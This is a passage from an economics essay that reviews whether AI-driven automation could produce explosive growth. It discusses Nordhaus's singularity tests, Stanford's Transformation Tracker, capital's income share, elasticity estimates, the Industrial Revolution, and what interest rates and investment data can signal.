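The two sides also disagree about policy. Trammell and Patel consider a global, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to limit inequality after full automation. Albrecht replies that if savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, the tax will lead them to build fewer machines, which lowers wages for as long as workers still matter to production. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, questions both sides' assumption that people will still own the capital and governments will still enforce their property rights. Whether that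 assumption holds could matter more than anything else in the debate, but it concerns who receives capital's income rather than capital's share of total income.

Other critics argue that people will always pay for things made or performed by people. Trammell takes up this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In one example, machine-made goods (K) and human services (L) give a consumer satisfaction of

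10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Human services can never add more than a tenth as much as machine-made goods. But with labor (L) fixed at 1, their share of spending rises from 9 percent when capital (K) is 1 to 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The share rises because the consumer has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing. If machines can build more machines without help, K can grow extremely fast while labor's share of spending rises toward 100 percent.

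Trammell doubts that this will happen in the long run. Land and other natural resources may also stay scarce, and governments might spend without limit on military equipment to outdo one another. People also have limited time, so better machine-made entertainment could crowd out concerts even if the tickets were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation now account for 1.1 percent of American GDP. But a temporary rise in the labor share on the way to full automation seems quite possible, and anyone waiting for the share to collapse would then fail to notice that machines were already building more machines without workers.

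## What do the published scoreboards show?

A fall in labor's share is stronger evidence of approaching explosive growth if other statistics are also moving as the theory predicts. In 2015 Nordhaus put together a set of tests based on such statistics, which he hoped would become a "running scoreboard" of whether growth was about to accelerate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing a scoreboard in June 2026, with monthly updates. Neither shows decisive evidence that explosive growth is approaching, but both include some positive results.

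### A model with information capital

Nordhaus assumes that information capital, such as computers and software, becomes 10 percent more productive every year while the only other input stays constant. He calls that input labor, but it also stands for buildings, vehicles and all other capital. With σ at 1.25, information capital earns a growing share of income, so its steady improvement adds more and more to total growth, and the extra output funds more information capital. Growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a "singularity", at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

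Wages also grow rapidly, tripling during year 80 of the simulation. Because σ is 1.25 and labor does not improve, they grow four fifths as fast as output per worker, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

Nordhaus used this model to derive six signs to look for in American data. Productivity and wages should grow faster. Capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to output, and information capital's share of all capital should rise, and the prices of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate. His seventh test, based on Baumol's argument, is whether consumers shift their spending toward the goods that improve fastest.

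### What consumers bought

The seventh test uses up to 89 categories of consumer spending, with some data going back to 1929. Nordhaus checked whether a category's share of spending grew when its price rose relative to other prices. From 1929 to 2012, a 1 percent rise in relative price was associated with a 0.44 percent rise in share, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.56. Pooling shorter periods gives about 0.81. The estimate for 1990 to 2013 alone is about 1.17, which would favor acceleration, but it is not statistically significant.

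Even within information technology, the share of spending did not always rise as prices fell. Prices of information equipment fell by 21 percent a year, and its share of spending rose by 5 percent a year. Video equipment also became much cheaper, but its share fell. The share of internet services grew by 25 percent a year while their price fell by only 5 percent, probably because they were new and households were still signing up.

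In a group of well-measured industries, shifts in spending created a tiny bottleneck, lowering consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and by only 0.015 points without gasoline. A shift that raised growth would also take a long time to matter. In an example from Nordhaus, computers start with 2 percent of spending, their productivity grows 10 points a year faster than elsewhere, and the elasticity is 1.25. After ten years, their share of spending is 2.6 percent, and total growth is 0.06 points higher.

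### Seven tests become six

In a revision dated January 2017, Nordhaus removed three tests from the tally, including the consumer test, and added two new ones. If consumers moved all their spending to goods whose productivity rises by 10 percent a year, total growth would reach 10 percent and stay there. For growth to keep accelerating, machines must help produce more machines.

| Test | American data | 2015 | 2017 |
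|---|---|---|---|
| σ above one | his own estimates range from 0.5 to 1.3 | not used | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | TFP growth slightly lower after 1990 | negative | negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | up 0.47 points a year since 2000 | positive | positive |
| Capital goods getting cheaper faster, relative to wages | 1.5% a year in the 1990s, 0.5% in 2000–2012 | negative | dropped |
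| Ratio of capital to output rising rapidly | fell in every period since 1960 | negative | negative |
| Information capital's share of capital rising | from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | positive | positive |
| Wage growth rising | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | negative | dropped |
| Consumers shifting to fast-improving goods | slight shift away from them | negative | not counted |
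| Hidden productivity growth outside information technology | no general acceleration | not used | negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative in 2015, and four of the six were negative or ambiguous in 2017. The change in the count matters little, because some of the negative results nearly duplicate each other. In the model, wages accelerate only because output per worker does, so the wage test mostly repeats the productivity test.

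Estimates of σ in the new test depend heavily on assumptions about technical change. For 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimated σ at 1.08 if technical change favored neither input and at 0.66 if it favored one of them at a constant rate. For 1965 to 2014, the figures are 1.19 and 0.83. Both methods give a higher σ after 1965 than before. Under the first assumption, an economist watching σ would have seen it pass one during decades when productivity growth slowed sharply.

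Nordhaus also compared the prices and shares of different kinds of capital. For information-processing equipment, he got an elasticity of 1.57 over 1929 to 2015, but only 0.71 for 2000 to 2015. For intellectual property, which includes software and research, the recent figure is 1.28. These elasticities measure substitution between kinds of capital, so they are poor evidence on whether computers replace workers.

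The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss most of what information technology contributes. If computers improve much faster than statisticians record, industries that use them, such as airlines, would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs, and their measured TFP growth would rise. Nordhaus found no such general rise between 1987 and 2014. The only industry that stood out was computers and electronics itself, where TFP grew 8 percent a year.

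That check does not cover what households buy directly. Nordhaus puts their purchases of information technology at 2.5 percent of GDP and supposes that statistics understate productivity growth there by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper limit. Total productivity growth would then be understated by 0.25 points (2.5 percent of 10), not the 0.025 points he concludes. That error would be large next to TFP growth of about 1 percent a year, but much too small to hide explosive growth.

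The article appeared in a journal in 2021 with the same six tests as the 2017 revision. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, Nordhaus still concludes that the singularity is not near. He calls this conclusion tentative and adds that the tests "can give early warning signs". Several spreadsheets in the archive of his data and code (2021) date from 2014 and 2016, so the published article mostly describes the economy before generative AI.

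### How far away is 80 percent?

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated how long the trends would take to reach the levels at which growth explodes in his model. If capital's share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it reaches 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The record low in labor's share hardly changes this estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share of nonfarm business output at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47.3 percent for everything else. At the same pace, that remainder would reach 80 percent in about 2096.

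A straight line is a less strange way to predict capital's share than it seems, because the acceleration in the model is mostly in output. Capital's share can't exceed 100 percent, so its rise must eventually slow. The hypothetical economy from earlier can show how much this curve matters. It saves 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and starts with a capital share of 40 percent. In this example, σ is 1.25 and all of the economy's capital improves by 10 percent a year.

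| Year | Capital's share | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 47% | 7% |
| 20 | 55% | 10% |
| 30 | 64% | 13% |
| 40 | 74% | 19% |
| 46 | 80% | 25% |

Capital's share rises by 0.7 points a year in the first decade and by about 1 point a year in the fourth. An economist who extended the first decade's trend in a straight line would expect the share to reach 80 percent in year 57, only 11 years later than the actual date of year 46. The last column is more informative, because it shows that an economy on this path would grow by 5 percent a year from the start. The United States is therefore not on this path, even though its capital share has been rising at almost the same rate.

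The choice between linear and exponential extrapolation matters much more for information capital. Its share of the capital stock rose by 5.5 points in 52 years. The share would reach 80 percent in about 2670 if it kept rising by the same number of points a year, or in about 2150 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate, which is the method Nordhaus used. Because the range is so wide, one can say little more than "more than 100 years."

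The model also counts only information capital as capital, while the capital share in the data, which Nordhaus extended to 2100, includes income from assets such as office buildings and trucks. Computing, communications and software earn perhaps 4 percent of income. If σ is 1.25 and effective information capital grows 15 percent a year faster than other inputs, that share would take more than 160 years to reach 80 percent.

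All of these dates assume that σ and the rate of improvement stay as they are. This seems to me the main weakness of the exercise, since the reason AI matters is that it might change them. If σ rose to 2 and effective capital grew by 30 percent a year relative to labor, capital's share would go from 47 to 80 percent in about 11 years. The trend since 2000 is not evidence for or against such a change.

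### Hanson's reading and the replies

In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson treats the results as evidence against this particular model. He counts four of six predictions as having the wrong sign and adds that the best estimates of σ are below one. He points out that other models of a singularity are possible, praises Nordhaus for setting a standard, and asks whether anyone can find a simple model that fits the data better.

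One reader of the post suggested that the value of a calculation might halve every year as its price halved. This means an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one between computing and other inputs. Total spending on computing would then stay the same however much people used, and its share of income would never grow.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Nordhaus had looked for the singularity in historical data, where it would be invisible almost by definition until it had happened. This is wrong for Nordhaus's own model, in which capital's share climbs for decades before growth becomes extreme. The objection is fair if the danger is a sudden change in what machines can do, because the tests could then all be negative the year before that change.

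In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, he would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 percent, but would still see a meaningful chance of one soon. He also thought that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly recent data and on strong assumptions about how technology changes. The participants compared Nordhaus's approach with that of David Roodman, who fitted a curve with random shocks to the long history of economic growth and made fewer assumptions about its causes. Roodman's data include past accelerations, unlike the American series, but his model has no variable like capital's share that one could check today.

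Some later models also lead to runaway growth without Nordhaus's main assumption. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn from data, and data and capital make each other more useful. Together they can make output infinite in finite time, though neither can sustain an explosion alone. Capital and labor need not start out as gross substitutes in this model, so a σ below one would count against Nordhaus's route to explosive growth but not against this one.

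### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its scoreboard on June 10 as the "Takeoff Tracker" and later renamed it the "Transformation Tracker". Erik Brynjolfsson directs the Lab, and Philip Trammell is on the research team. They define transformation as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

Of the six tests in Nordhaus's 2021 article, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps three: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of capital. It leaves out σ and unrecorded productivity growth because regular estimates of both are hard to get. The Lab hopes to add unrecorded productivity growth from its own project on GDP-B, a broader measure of output.

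It drops the ratio of capital to output for a different reason. The ratio could move either way. Nordhaus expects it to rise, and the Lab expects it to fall eventually, as each machine produces more. In the economy in the table above, both can happen, depending on how one counts machines. If one ignores quality, capital falls from three years of output to two by year 20. If one counts a machine that is twice as good as two machines, the ratio rises almost fivefold. National accounts adjust for quality much better in some kinds of equipment than in others, so the official ratio could go up or down on the way to an explosion.

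The additions are output growth, labor productivity growth, the ten-year real interest rate, energy use, electricity generation, and two network-adjusted capital shares, which are calculated by tracing each dollar down the supply chain. Interest rates are included because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Energy is included because a large stock of new machines would need power. But energy use could stay modest for a long time if the machines become much more efficient. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s.

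### How the Lab grades a series

The Lab grades each of the 12 series as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence. It first converts shares into log odds, ln(share/(1 − share)), which have no upper or lower limit. It then fits a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model accounts for the tendency of a series above its trend one month or year to stay above it for a while.

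Next, to find out how far the series might wander by chance, a computer generates many artificial histories with the same trend and the same kind of random movements. It fits a new line to each, since the real trend might also be partly chance, and then simulates the years after 2019. The simulated values vary around the fitted line's 2010 level rather than continuing the trend.

Finally, the Lab compares a one-year average of the actual data with the simulated range. The series counts as contradictory evidence if that average is at or below the 20th percentile, neutral evidence between the 20th and 80th, mild evidence from the 80th to the 95th, and strong evidence from the 95th upward.

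These cutoffs are fairly lenient. A series that stayed around its 2010 level would still get a mild grade 15 percent of the time and a strong one 5 percent. With 12 independent series of this kind, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one strong grade on any given date.

### The readings so far

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported seven neutral series, three mild and two strong for May. On July 1 it reported six neutral, four mild, two strong and none contradictory.

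| | Neutral | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and productivity | growth of output, labor productivity and TFP | | |
| Capital's income | network-adjusted shares (two series) | | capital's share of income |
| Information capital | | information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research | software and research as a share of business capital |
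| Energy | total energy use | electricity generation | |
| Interest rates | | ten-year real rate | |

Only the grade for interest rates changed, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had set at neutral in the launch version. Markets set interest rates every day, but the government estimates the capital stock once a year, so several of the other grades could not have changed much between May and July even if the economy had. In the first version, Trammell commented that there was little evidence of a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data. In July, the Lab still judged overall that there was no decisive evidence.

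### What a strong reading means

The Lab itself describes both strong series as continuing their historical upward trends. Its rule gives rising series higher grades because it compares today's values with the 2010 level. Suppose a share rises by a steady 0.3 points a year, and its usual departures from trend have a standard deviation of 2 points. Leaving aside the conversion to log odds, the cutoff for a strong grade is 3.3 points above the 2010 level. The share passes that cutoff in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and is 4.8 points above the 2010 level by 2026, so it gets a strong grade even though its trend hasn't changed since the 1990s.

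The Lab chose this rule so that a persistent trend counts as evidence and a series that had been falling must recover before it earns a positive grade. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share climbs for decades before growth takes off, so we would expect a long, steady rise. But we would also expect one if profit margins were rising or companies were spending more on research. A strong grade means that a series is well above its 2010 level, not that it has sped up, and a reader looking for the effects of AI probably cares more about whether it has sped up. The Lab could publish a second grade alongside the first, centered on the old trend extended to the present.

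Some of the mild grades are more interesting. Information equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered, which is a real change of direction. But it has only returned to its level of the early 2000s, and no transformation followed then. The share also depends on prices, because the Lab values equipment at current cost. A shortage that made chips more expensive would raise the share without adding any computing power.

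### Twelve series, but fewer independent signs

If the 12 series were independent and had all stayed around their 2010 levels, the chance of six or more reaching mild or strong would be about 2 percent. The result is less significant than it sounds because the series overlap a great deal. Labor productivity growth and TFP growth are both calculated from output growth, so one good year for output would lift all three. Electricity generation and total energy use also overlap, and the three measures of capital's income all rise if profits do.

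Software is part of two of the three measures of information capital, so a single software purchase can raise both. Suppose a company has $100 of capital, including $8 of software and $12 of research, and it buys another $4 of software. Software rises from 40 to 50 percent of software and research combined, and the two together rise from 20 to 23 percent of the company's capital.

A data center construction boom could move most of the positive series at once. Companies would buy servers and software and use more electricity, and their borrowing could push up interest rates. This could happen before AI replaced many workers, or even if the investment turned out to be a mistake. So the five positive readings other than capital's share may amount to little more than one piece of evidence, that companies are investing heavily in information technology.

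Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) reached a similar view with different measures in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They group public data into AI's capabilities and costs, firms' investment and adoption, and productivity and jobs. They use neither σ nor capital's share. They find rapid progress in AI's capabilities and costs and booming investment, but no broad change in productivity or jobs, and describe the economy as being in a buildout phase. Spending on software, data centers and computers added noticeably to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, though equipment imports offset much of it in some quarters.

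Soto and colleagues also group industries by exposure to AI and track labor productivity in each group, which neither Nordhaus nor Stanford's tracker does. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but this was also true before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. If it did widen, an investment boom would be a less likely explanation than it is for most of Stanford's positive readings, because the gain would have to appear in the hourly output of AI users. More capital per worker could still explain part of the widening.

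## Would these measures move before growth does?

If a new kind of machine raises σ from 0.5 to 1.5 overnight in an economy where capital earns 40 percent of income, output and incomes need not change on the first day, because the economy still has the same machines and workers. The higher σ matters only as capital becomes more abundant, and it then changes capital's share of income sooner than it changes output. If effective capital per worker grows by 3 percent a year, after five years capital's share is almost 5 percentage points higher than it would have been at the old σ, while output is only 0.4 percent higher. This is the best theoretical argument for using capital's share as a leading indicator. The argument is much weaker if growth speeds up because machines improve faster, since output then responds immediately.

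### The timing in the models

In the CES function, the ratio of capital income to labor income grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, if workers themselves don't improve. For capital's share to go from 40 to 80 percent, the ratio has to rise from 0.67 to 4. That is a sixfold increase, or 1.79 log points. If effective capital per worker grows by 15 percent a year, compounded continuously,

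years needed = 1.79 ÷ [0.15 × (σ − 1)/σ].

This gives 131 years if σ is 1.1, about 60 if σ is 1.25, about 24 if σ is 2, and 12 if capital and labor are perfect substitutes.

Sixty years looks like a generous warning, but output is already growing fast when the period begins. In this economy,

growth of output per worker = capital's share × growth of effective capital per worker.

When capital's share is 40 percent, output per worker grows by 6 percent a year, compared with 2.4 percent for American output per hour over the past year. People would notice the faster growth well before the drift in capital's share, so the share would give warning only of the later rise in growth, from 6 to 12 percent.

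In a weak-links economy, the elasticity might not give even that much warning. In one version of the simple task model from earlier, the cross-task elasticity is 0.5 and machines do half of all tasks at the start. Effective capital again grows by 15 percent a year, and firms automate tasks just fast enough to offset the falling cost of the tasks that machines already do.

| Year | σ = 1.25: capital's share (growth) | σ = 2: capital's share (growth) | Weak links: capital's share (growth) | Weak links: tasks automated |
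|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% (6.0%) | 40% (6.0%) | 40% (7.5%) | 50% |
| 10 | 47% (7.1%) | 59% (8.8%) | 40% (10.2%) | 68% |
| 20 | 55% (8.2%) | 75% (11.2%) | 40% (12.3%) | 82% |
| 40 | 69% (10.3%) | 93% (14.0%) | 40% (14.3%) | 95% |
| 60 | 80% (12.0%) | 98% (14.8%) | 40% (14.8%) | 99% |

Growth nearly doubles in the weak-links economy while capital's share stays at 40 percent. If machines then took over the last one percent of tasks, the share would jump to 100 percent. I chose the pace of automation so that the two forces balance exactly, which would be a coincidence in reality. But the share could also fall if automation were slower, or rise gently if it were faster. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, growth looks the same for decades whether or not people keep some tasks forever.

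Capital's share is more useful if the acceleration begins in a small part of the economy. Suppose AI capital earns 1 percent of income, grows by 50 percent a year in effective terms, and has an elasticity of 2 with everything else. At first it adds half a point to growth, which is easy to mistake for a good year. Its share of income doubles in less than three years and reaches 10 percent in just under ten, when it adds 5 points to growth. The contribution to growth rises in step with the share, so strictly speaking the share is a coincident indicator. But a doubling from 1 to 2 percent of income would be much easier to see than an extra half point of growth if statisticians recorded the income of AI capital separately, which they don't at present.

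### How soon anyone could tell

Suppose wages rise by 2.5 percent a year relative to the rental price of capital. If σ stays at 0.5, capital's share falls from 40 to 38.5 percent in five years. If σ jumps to 1.5 at the start, the share rises to 41.5 percent instead. Even this large change in σ makes a difference of only 3 points. A rise from 0.9 to 1.1, which also crosses one, makes a difference of 0.6 points.

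Ordinary fluctuations are about as large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labor share mostly stayed within a 3-point band from 2010 until its recent record lows. None of the explanations for its movements within that band requires a change in σ.

A rough calculation shows how long an analyst might have to wait to detect a change in σ. It assumes that profit margins and other influences unrelated to σ move capital's share up or down by a typical 0.7 points a year, and that these movements don't reverse. Over n years, this noise adds up to a typical 0.7 × √n points. The jump in σ from 0.5 to 1.5 shifts the share by 0.6 points a year, so its effect reaches twice the size of the noise after about five and a half years. The rise from 0.9 to 1.1 takes 136 years to reach that threshold, because a signal one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect. Both figures are optimistic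 in assuming that the analyst knows exactly what the share would have done at the old σ.

The wait is much shorter if machines get cheap quickly. If wages rise by 10 percent a year relative to the rental price of capital, the same test takes four months to detect the large jump and eight or nine years to detect the small one. So the share is informative mainly when the price of capital is already falling fast, and in that case the price itself is an earlier signal.

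This statistical problem matters more than publication delays, even when estimates of σ arrive three years late. Revisions can also matter more than delays, since starting to count research as investment can lower the measured labor share by more than the five-year signal.

Firms add delays of their own. Bontadini and colleagues note that a company has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and reorganize its suppliers before it can use AI fully. During that period, income shares lag behind the substitution that cheaper AI has made profitable. They regard the falling price of AI services as the leading indicator and income shares as later, indirect evidence. That order seems right, but a falling price gives the same signal whether σ is 0.5 or 1.5. It indicates that a change is coming, but not whether AI will end up with a larger or smaller share of income.

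### Does the elasticity itself drift?

All of this assumes that σ jumps once. Growiec and Mućk (2015), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, let σ vary over time in American data beginning in 1948. They tried four formulas, each making σ depend on a different variable: relative income shares, the relative price of labor, effective capital per worker, or capital per unit of output. When they estimated the whole system at once, three of the formulas put σ at 0.8 to 0.85 until the mid-1980s and at about 0.7 later. In the fourth, σ started higher and fell further. A two-step method gave averages between 0.48 and 0.63 for the years after 2000.

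So σ seems to have fallen gradually during the decades when firms were buying computers, whereas the warning requires it to rise. Oberfield and Raval's estimates for manufacturing also fell over much of that period. The evidence is less certain than this agreement suggests. When Growiec and Mućk allowed for capital-augmenting progress, σ still declined, but the turn in the 1980s disappeared, and their system estimates could no longer rule out a constant σ. Single-equation estimates reversed the relationship between σ and capital per worker, probably because they reflected the business cycle.

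Their method also has a limitation as a warning device. In the version based on capital per unit of output,

σ = 0.795 × (K/Y relative to its typical postwar level)^1.032.

In this formula, σ can change only when K/Y does. If AI made existing machines better at replacing people, the formula would not reflect it until firms had accumulated more capital. Taken literally, it also implies that σ would pass one if K/Y rose 25 percent above its typical level, so a large enough building boom would push σ past one whatever firms built. The version based on income shares implies that σ can never cross one. Economists have no data from periods when σ was above one to help them choose between the two versions.

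Other researchers build a rising σ into the model. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, start from scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve steadily each time their computing power is multiplied by a given factor. Computing power grows exponentially, so they let the elasticity between AI-made and human-made goods rise in a straight line:

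σ = X × g × t.

Here g is the growth rate of effective computing, t is time in years, and X is how much σ rises when computing grows. They suggest about 1 for g and 0.05 for X, which would raise σ from zero to one in 20 years. If hardware and investment doubled g, it would take 10 years.

In this model, AI's share of spending would give some advance warning. If AI goods cost a tenth as much as human ones, they take 24 percent of spending when σ is 0.5, 50 percent when σ is one, and 76 percent when σ is 1.5. If they cost a hundredth as much, the shares are 9, 50 and 91 percent, so cheaper AI means less warning and a more abrupt change. But the dates are poorly supported, because the value of 0.05 comes from how fast AI models' prediction errors fall as the models grow, and nobody has shown that substitution for human work improves at the same rate.

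Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, recently found evidence to the contrary. They treat AI as a separate kind of capital and fit their model to aggregate data. In their estimates, AI complements the combination of skilled workers and equipment, and its weight in production is still small. That small weight makes any estimate of AI's elasticity fragile, but it suggests that any rise in σ has not yet shown up in the national totals.

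### When England stopped depending on land

The Industrial Revolution is the closest precedent. Before it, the scarce input was land, which supplied food, feed for draft animals, and firewood. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates how much English output depended on land, capital and labor between 1250 and 1870, using a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents that can change after 1760.

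| Exponent on | Before 1760 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Capital | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Labor | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Land rents are the evidence that the exponents changed. If the exponents had stayed fixed, total land rents would have risen in proportion to the total wage bill. Rents rose only modestly after 1760 even though population and capital grew explosively, so land must have become less important. Doubling the population would have cut wages by about 38 percent with the old exponents, compared with 27 percent with those of 1860.

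Land's shrinking role explains much of the acceleration in growth. If Bouscasse and colleagues hold the exponents fixed, they need productivity growth of 16 percent a decade in the early nineteenth century to fit the data, but only 5 percent if they let land's role shrink. Most of what would otherwise look like a burst of general progress came from technology that replaced land, the scarce input. People who expect AI to cause explosive growth expect it to replace labor in roughly the same way.

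Measuring σ probably would not have warned an economist in 1750 of the growth to come. In *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?*, Wilde (2013) uses the timing of plagues, which changed the number of workers but not the amount of land, to estimate the elasticity between land and other inputs in preindustrial England, and finds that it was significantly below one. An economist who knew this would have concluded that land would go on holding back growth. The estimate was correct for the farms and forests of the time, but the technology it measured did not yet include steam engines.

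Land's share of income would have been a better guide, though perhaps not an early one. By these estimates, landowners went from earning more than twice as much as workers to earning about four fifths as much. Tracking this change as it happened would have required national figures for rents, wages and population, and Britain held its first census only in 1801. In 1817, the economist David Ricardo still expected landlords to take a growing share of income.

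The study also cannot establish whether land's share fell before growth sped up. Its data on rents and capital begin in 1760, so Bouscasse and colleagues assume that the exponents were constant until then, and they fix the later break in productivity growth at 1810. The fifty-year gap is therefore partly a product of their method. Bouscasse and colleagues also find that productivity had been growing by about 2 percent a decade since around 1600, so slow growth came before the substitution away from land, and faster growth came after it.

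Physical quantities might have been more revealing than incomes. Coal supplied 11 percent of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700, 61 percent in 1750, 79 percent in 1800 and 92 percent in 1850. Anyone tracking coal's share would have seen this substitute for land spreading more than a century before growth took off. But for most of that time coal provided heat rather than motion, and an observer in 1700 could not have known that it would soon drive machinery, so it would have been almost impossible to tell from coal's share when growth would take off.

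The direction of invention is another clue. Wilde finds that denser population, which made land scarcer, led to more land-saving innovation. Doubling density from its 1500 level raised the growth of land-enhancing productivity relative to labor-enhancing productivity by 0.22 percentage points a year. That is too slow to notice within a lifetime, although it adds up to about 25 percent over a century.

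England's transformation shows that rapid substitution can soon follow a low σ estimated on old technology. But one case cannot settle how AI would unfold. England's transformation also took generations, and its fastest growth was far below 20 percent a year.

### Interest rates

Financial markets react within minutes, and investors have money at stake in being right about the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In a standard model,

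real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × expected growth of consumption,

where θ is the percentage fall in the value of an extra dollar when consumption rises by one percent. If θ is 1 and people become certain that growth will rise from 2 to 30 percent, the rate rises by 28 points.

Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates, using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and long-term inflation forecasts for 89. Some earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship, but many used short-term rates, which central banks largely control. The new evidence is better, but it includes no country where people expected growth of 30 percent.

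In the original forum version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) went further, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds" with human-level AI within 20 years. That is a mistake, because a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year. The paper also cites the more relevant 30-year rate, which was then 1.6 percent.

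Even long-term rates respond surprisingly little to a moderate chance of explosive growth. Suppose that investors see a probability p that, by the time a bond matures in T years, either everyone will be so rich that its payment is worth almost nothing to them or everyone will be dead. The bond then loses a fraction p of its value today, and its yearly yield rises by

−ln(1 − p) / T.

A 10 percent probability of explosive growth raises the yield on a 30-year bond by 0.35 percentage points, a 50 percent probability by 2.3, and a 90 percent probability by 7.7. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth. They are weak evidence that investors have ruled it out, because government borrowing or a change in the inflation outlook could easily hide a rise of 0.35 points.

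Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, avoid some of these problems by studying how US government bond yields changed around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result held when they dropped any one, two or three releases. They also compared the fall with movements around Federal Reserve meetings, economic data releases and other events.

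The direction is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. In a standard model with θ = 2, this implies that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. Neither change fits well with news that AI is arriving faster.

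Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations for the falling yields. AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out. The gains may go to wealthy households that save most of them. AI may also make government debt safer by improving public finances. The post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Howard Kung and James Paron, also disputes that falling yields mean investors expect less growth. The data don't show which explanation is right. Andrews and Farboodi also report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. So investors do seem to react to AI, but an analyst who expected yields to rise would have read these reactions backwards.

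There are theoretical objections too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies to Chow and colleagues that economic growth "is not really one thing". This could matter if AI creates new goods. If people expect AI to produce a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, they may save more to afford it, even though they also expect to be richer.

Maresca (2025) models households that save to secure a larger share of wealth before transformative AI arrives. In the model, interest rates still face upward pressure well before any breakthrough, which supports using them as a leading indicator. But interest rates diverge from the rental price of capital, because households accept lower returns in exchange for a better position later. Most economists construct the rental price from interest rates, so they could misjudge σ in the period when an accurate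 estimate would be most useful.

A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because an ordinary boom could cause one. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, concludes from the 1990s that new technology can push up real rates by increasing demand for investment. Silicon Valley's hopes for AI have affected rates less than one might expect, a puzzle that Halperin discusses in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Interest rates can reflect only what investors already believe, so they would not rise ahead of an acceleration that investors did not expect.

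### Investment and share prices

Firms have to build data centers before they can sell their output, so investment almost necessarily comes early. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses investment to infer what technology companies expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the paper puts the figure at $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, about 19 percent of American private investment in fixed assets.

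In Wachter and Wachter's model, productivity in the AI sector has to jump about 2.7-fold to make this spending worthwhile. They then suppose that for two years there is a 50 percent chance each year of another jump of the same size. Under that assumption, economic growth rises on average from 2 to 7 percent.

The method puts a number on the boom, but that number depends on companies being right. The 2.7-fold jump is what would justify their spending, and it may never happen if executives are investing mainly because they fear falling behind their rivals. The model also leaves out frictions such as shortages of power, chips and construction workers. Investment is an early signal and easy to observe, but it would have given a false alarm in any past boom that ended badly. It could also miss an acceleration that came from better software running on existing chips.

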